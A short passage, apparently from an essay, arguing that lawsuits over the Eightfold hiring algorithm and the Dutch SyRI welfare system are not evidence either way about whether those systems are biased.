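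Cases can also be misleading in the other direction. Claimants choose the law that gives them the best chance of winning, and the National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case don't have to prove that the algorithm was biased. The absence of a discrimination claim is therefore no evidence that Eightfold's scores are fair. In the SyRI case, the judges ruled against the Dutch system partly because they could not find out whether it was biased, so their judgment is not evidence that it was.
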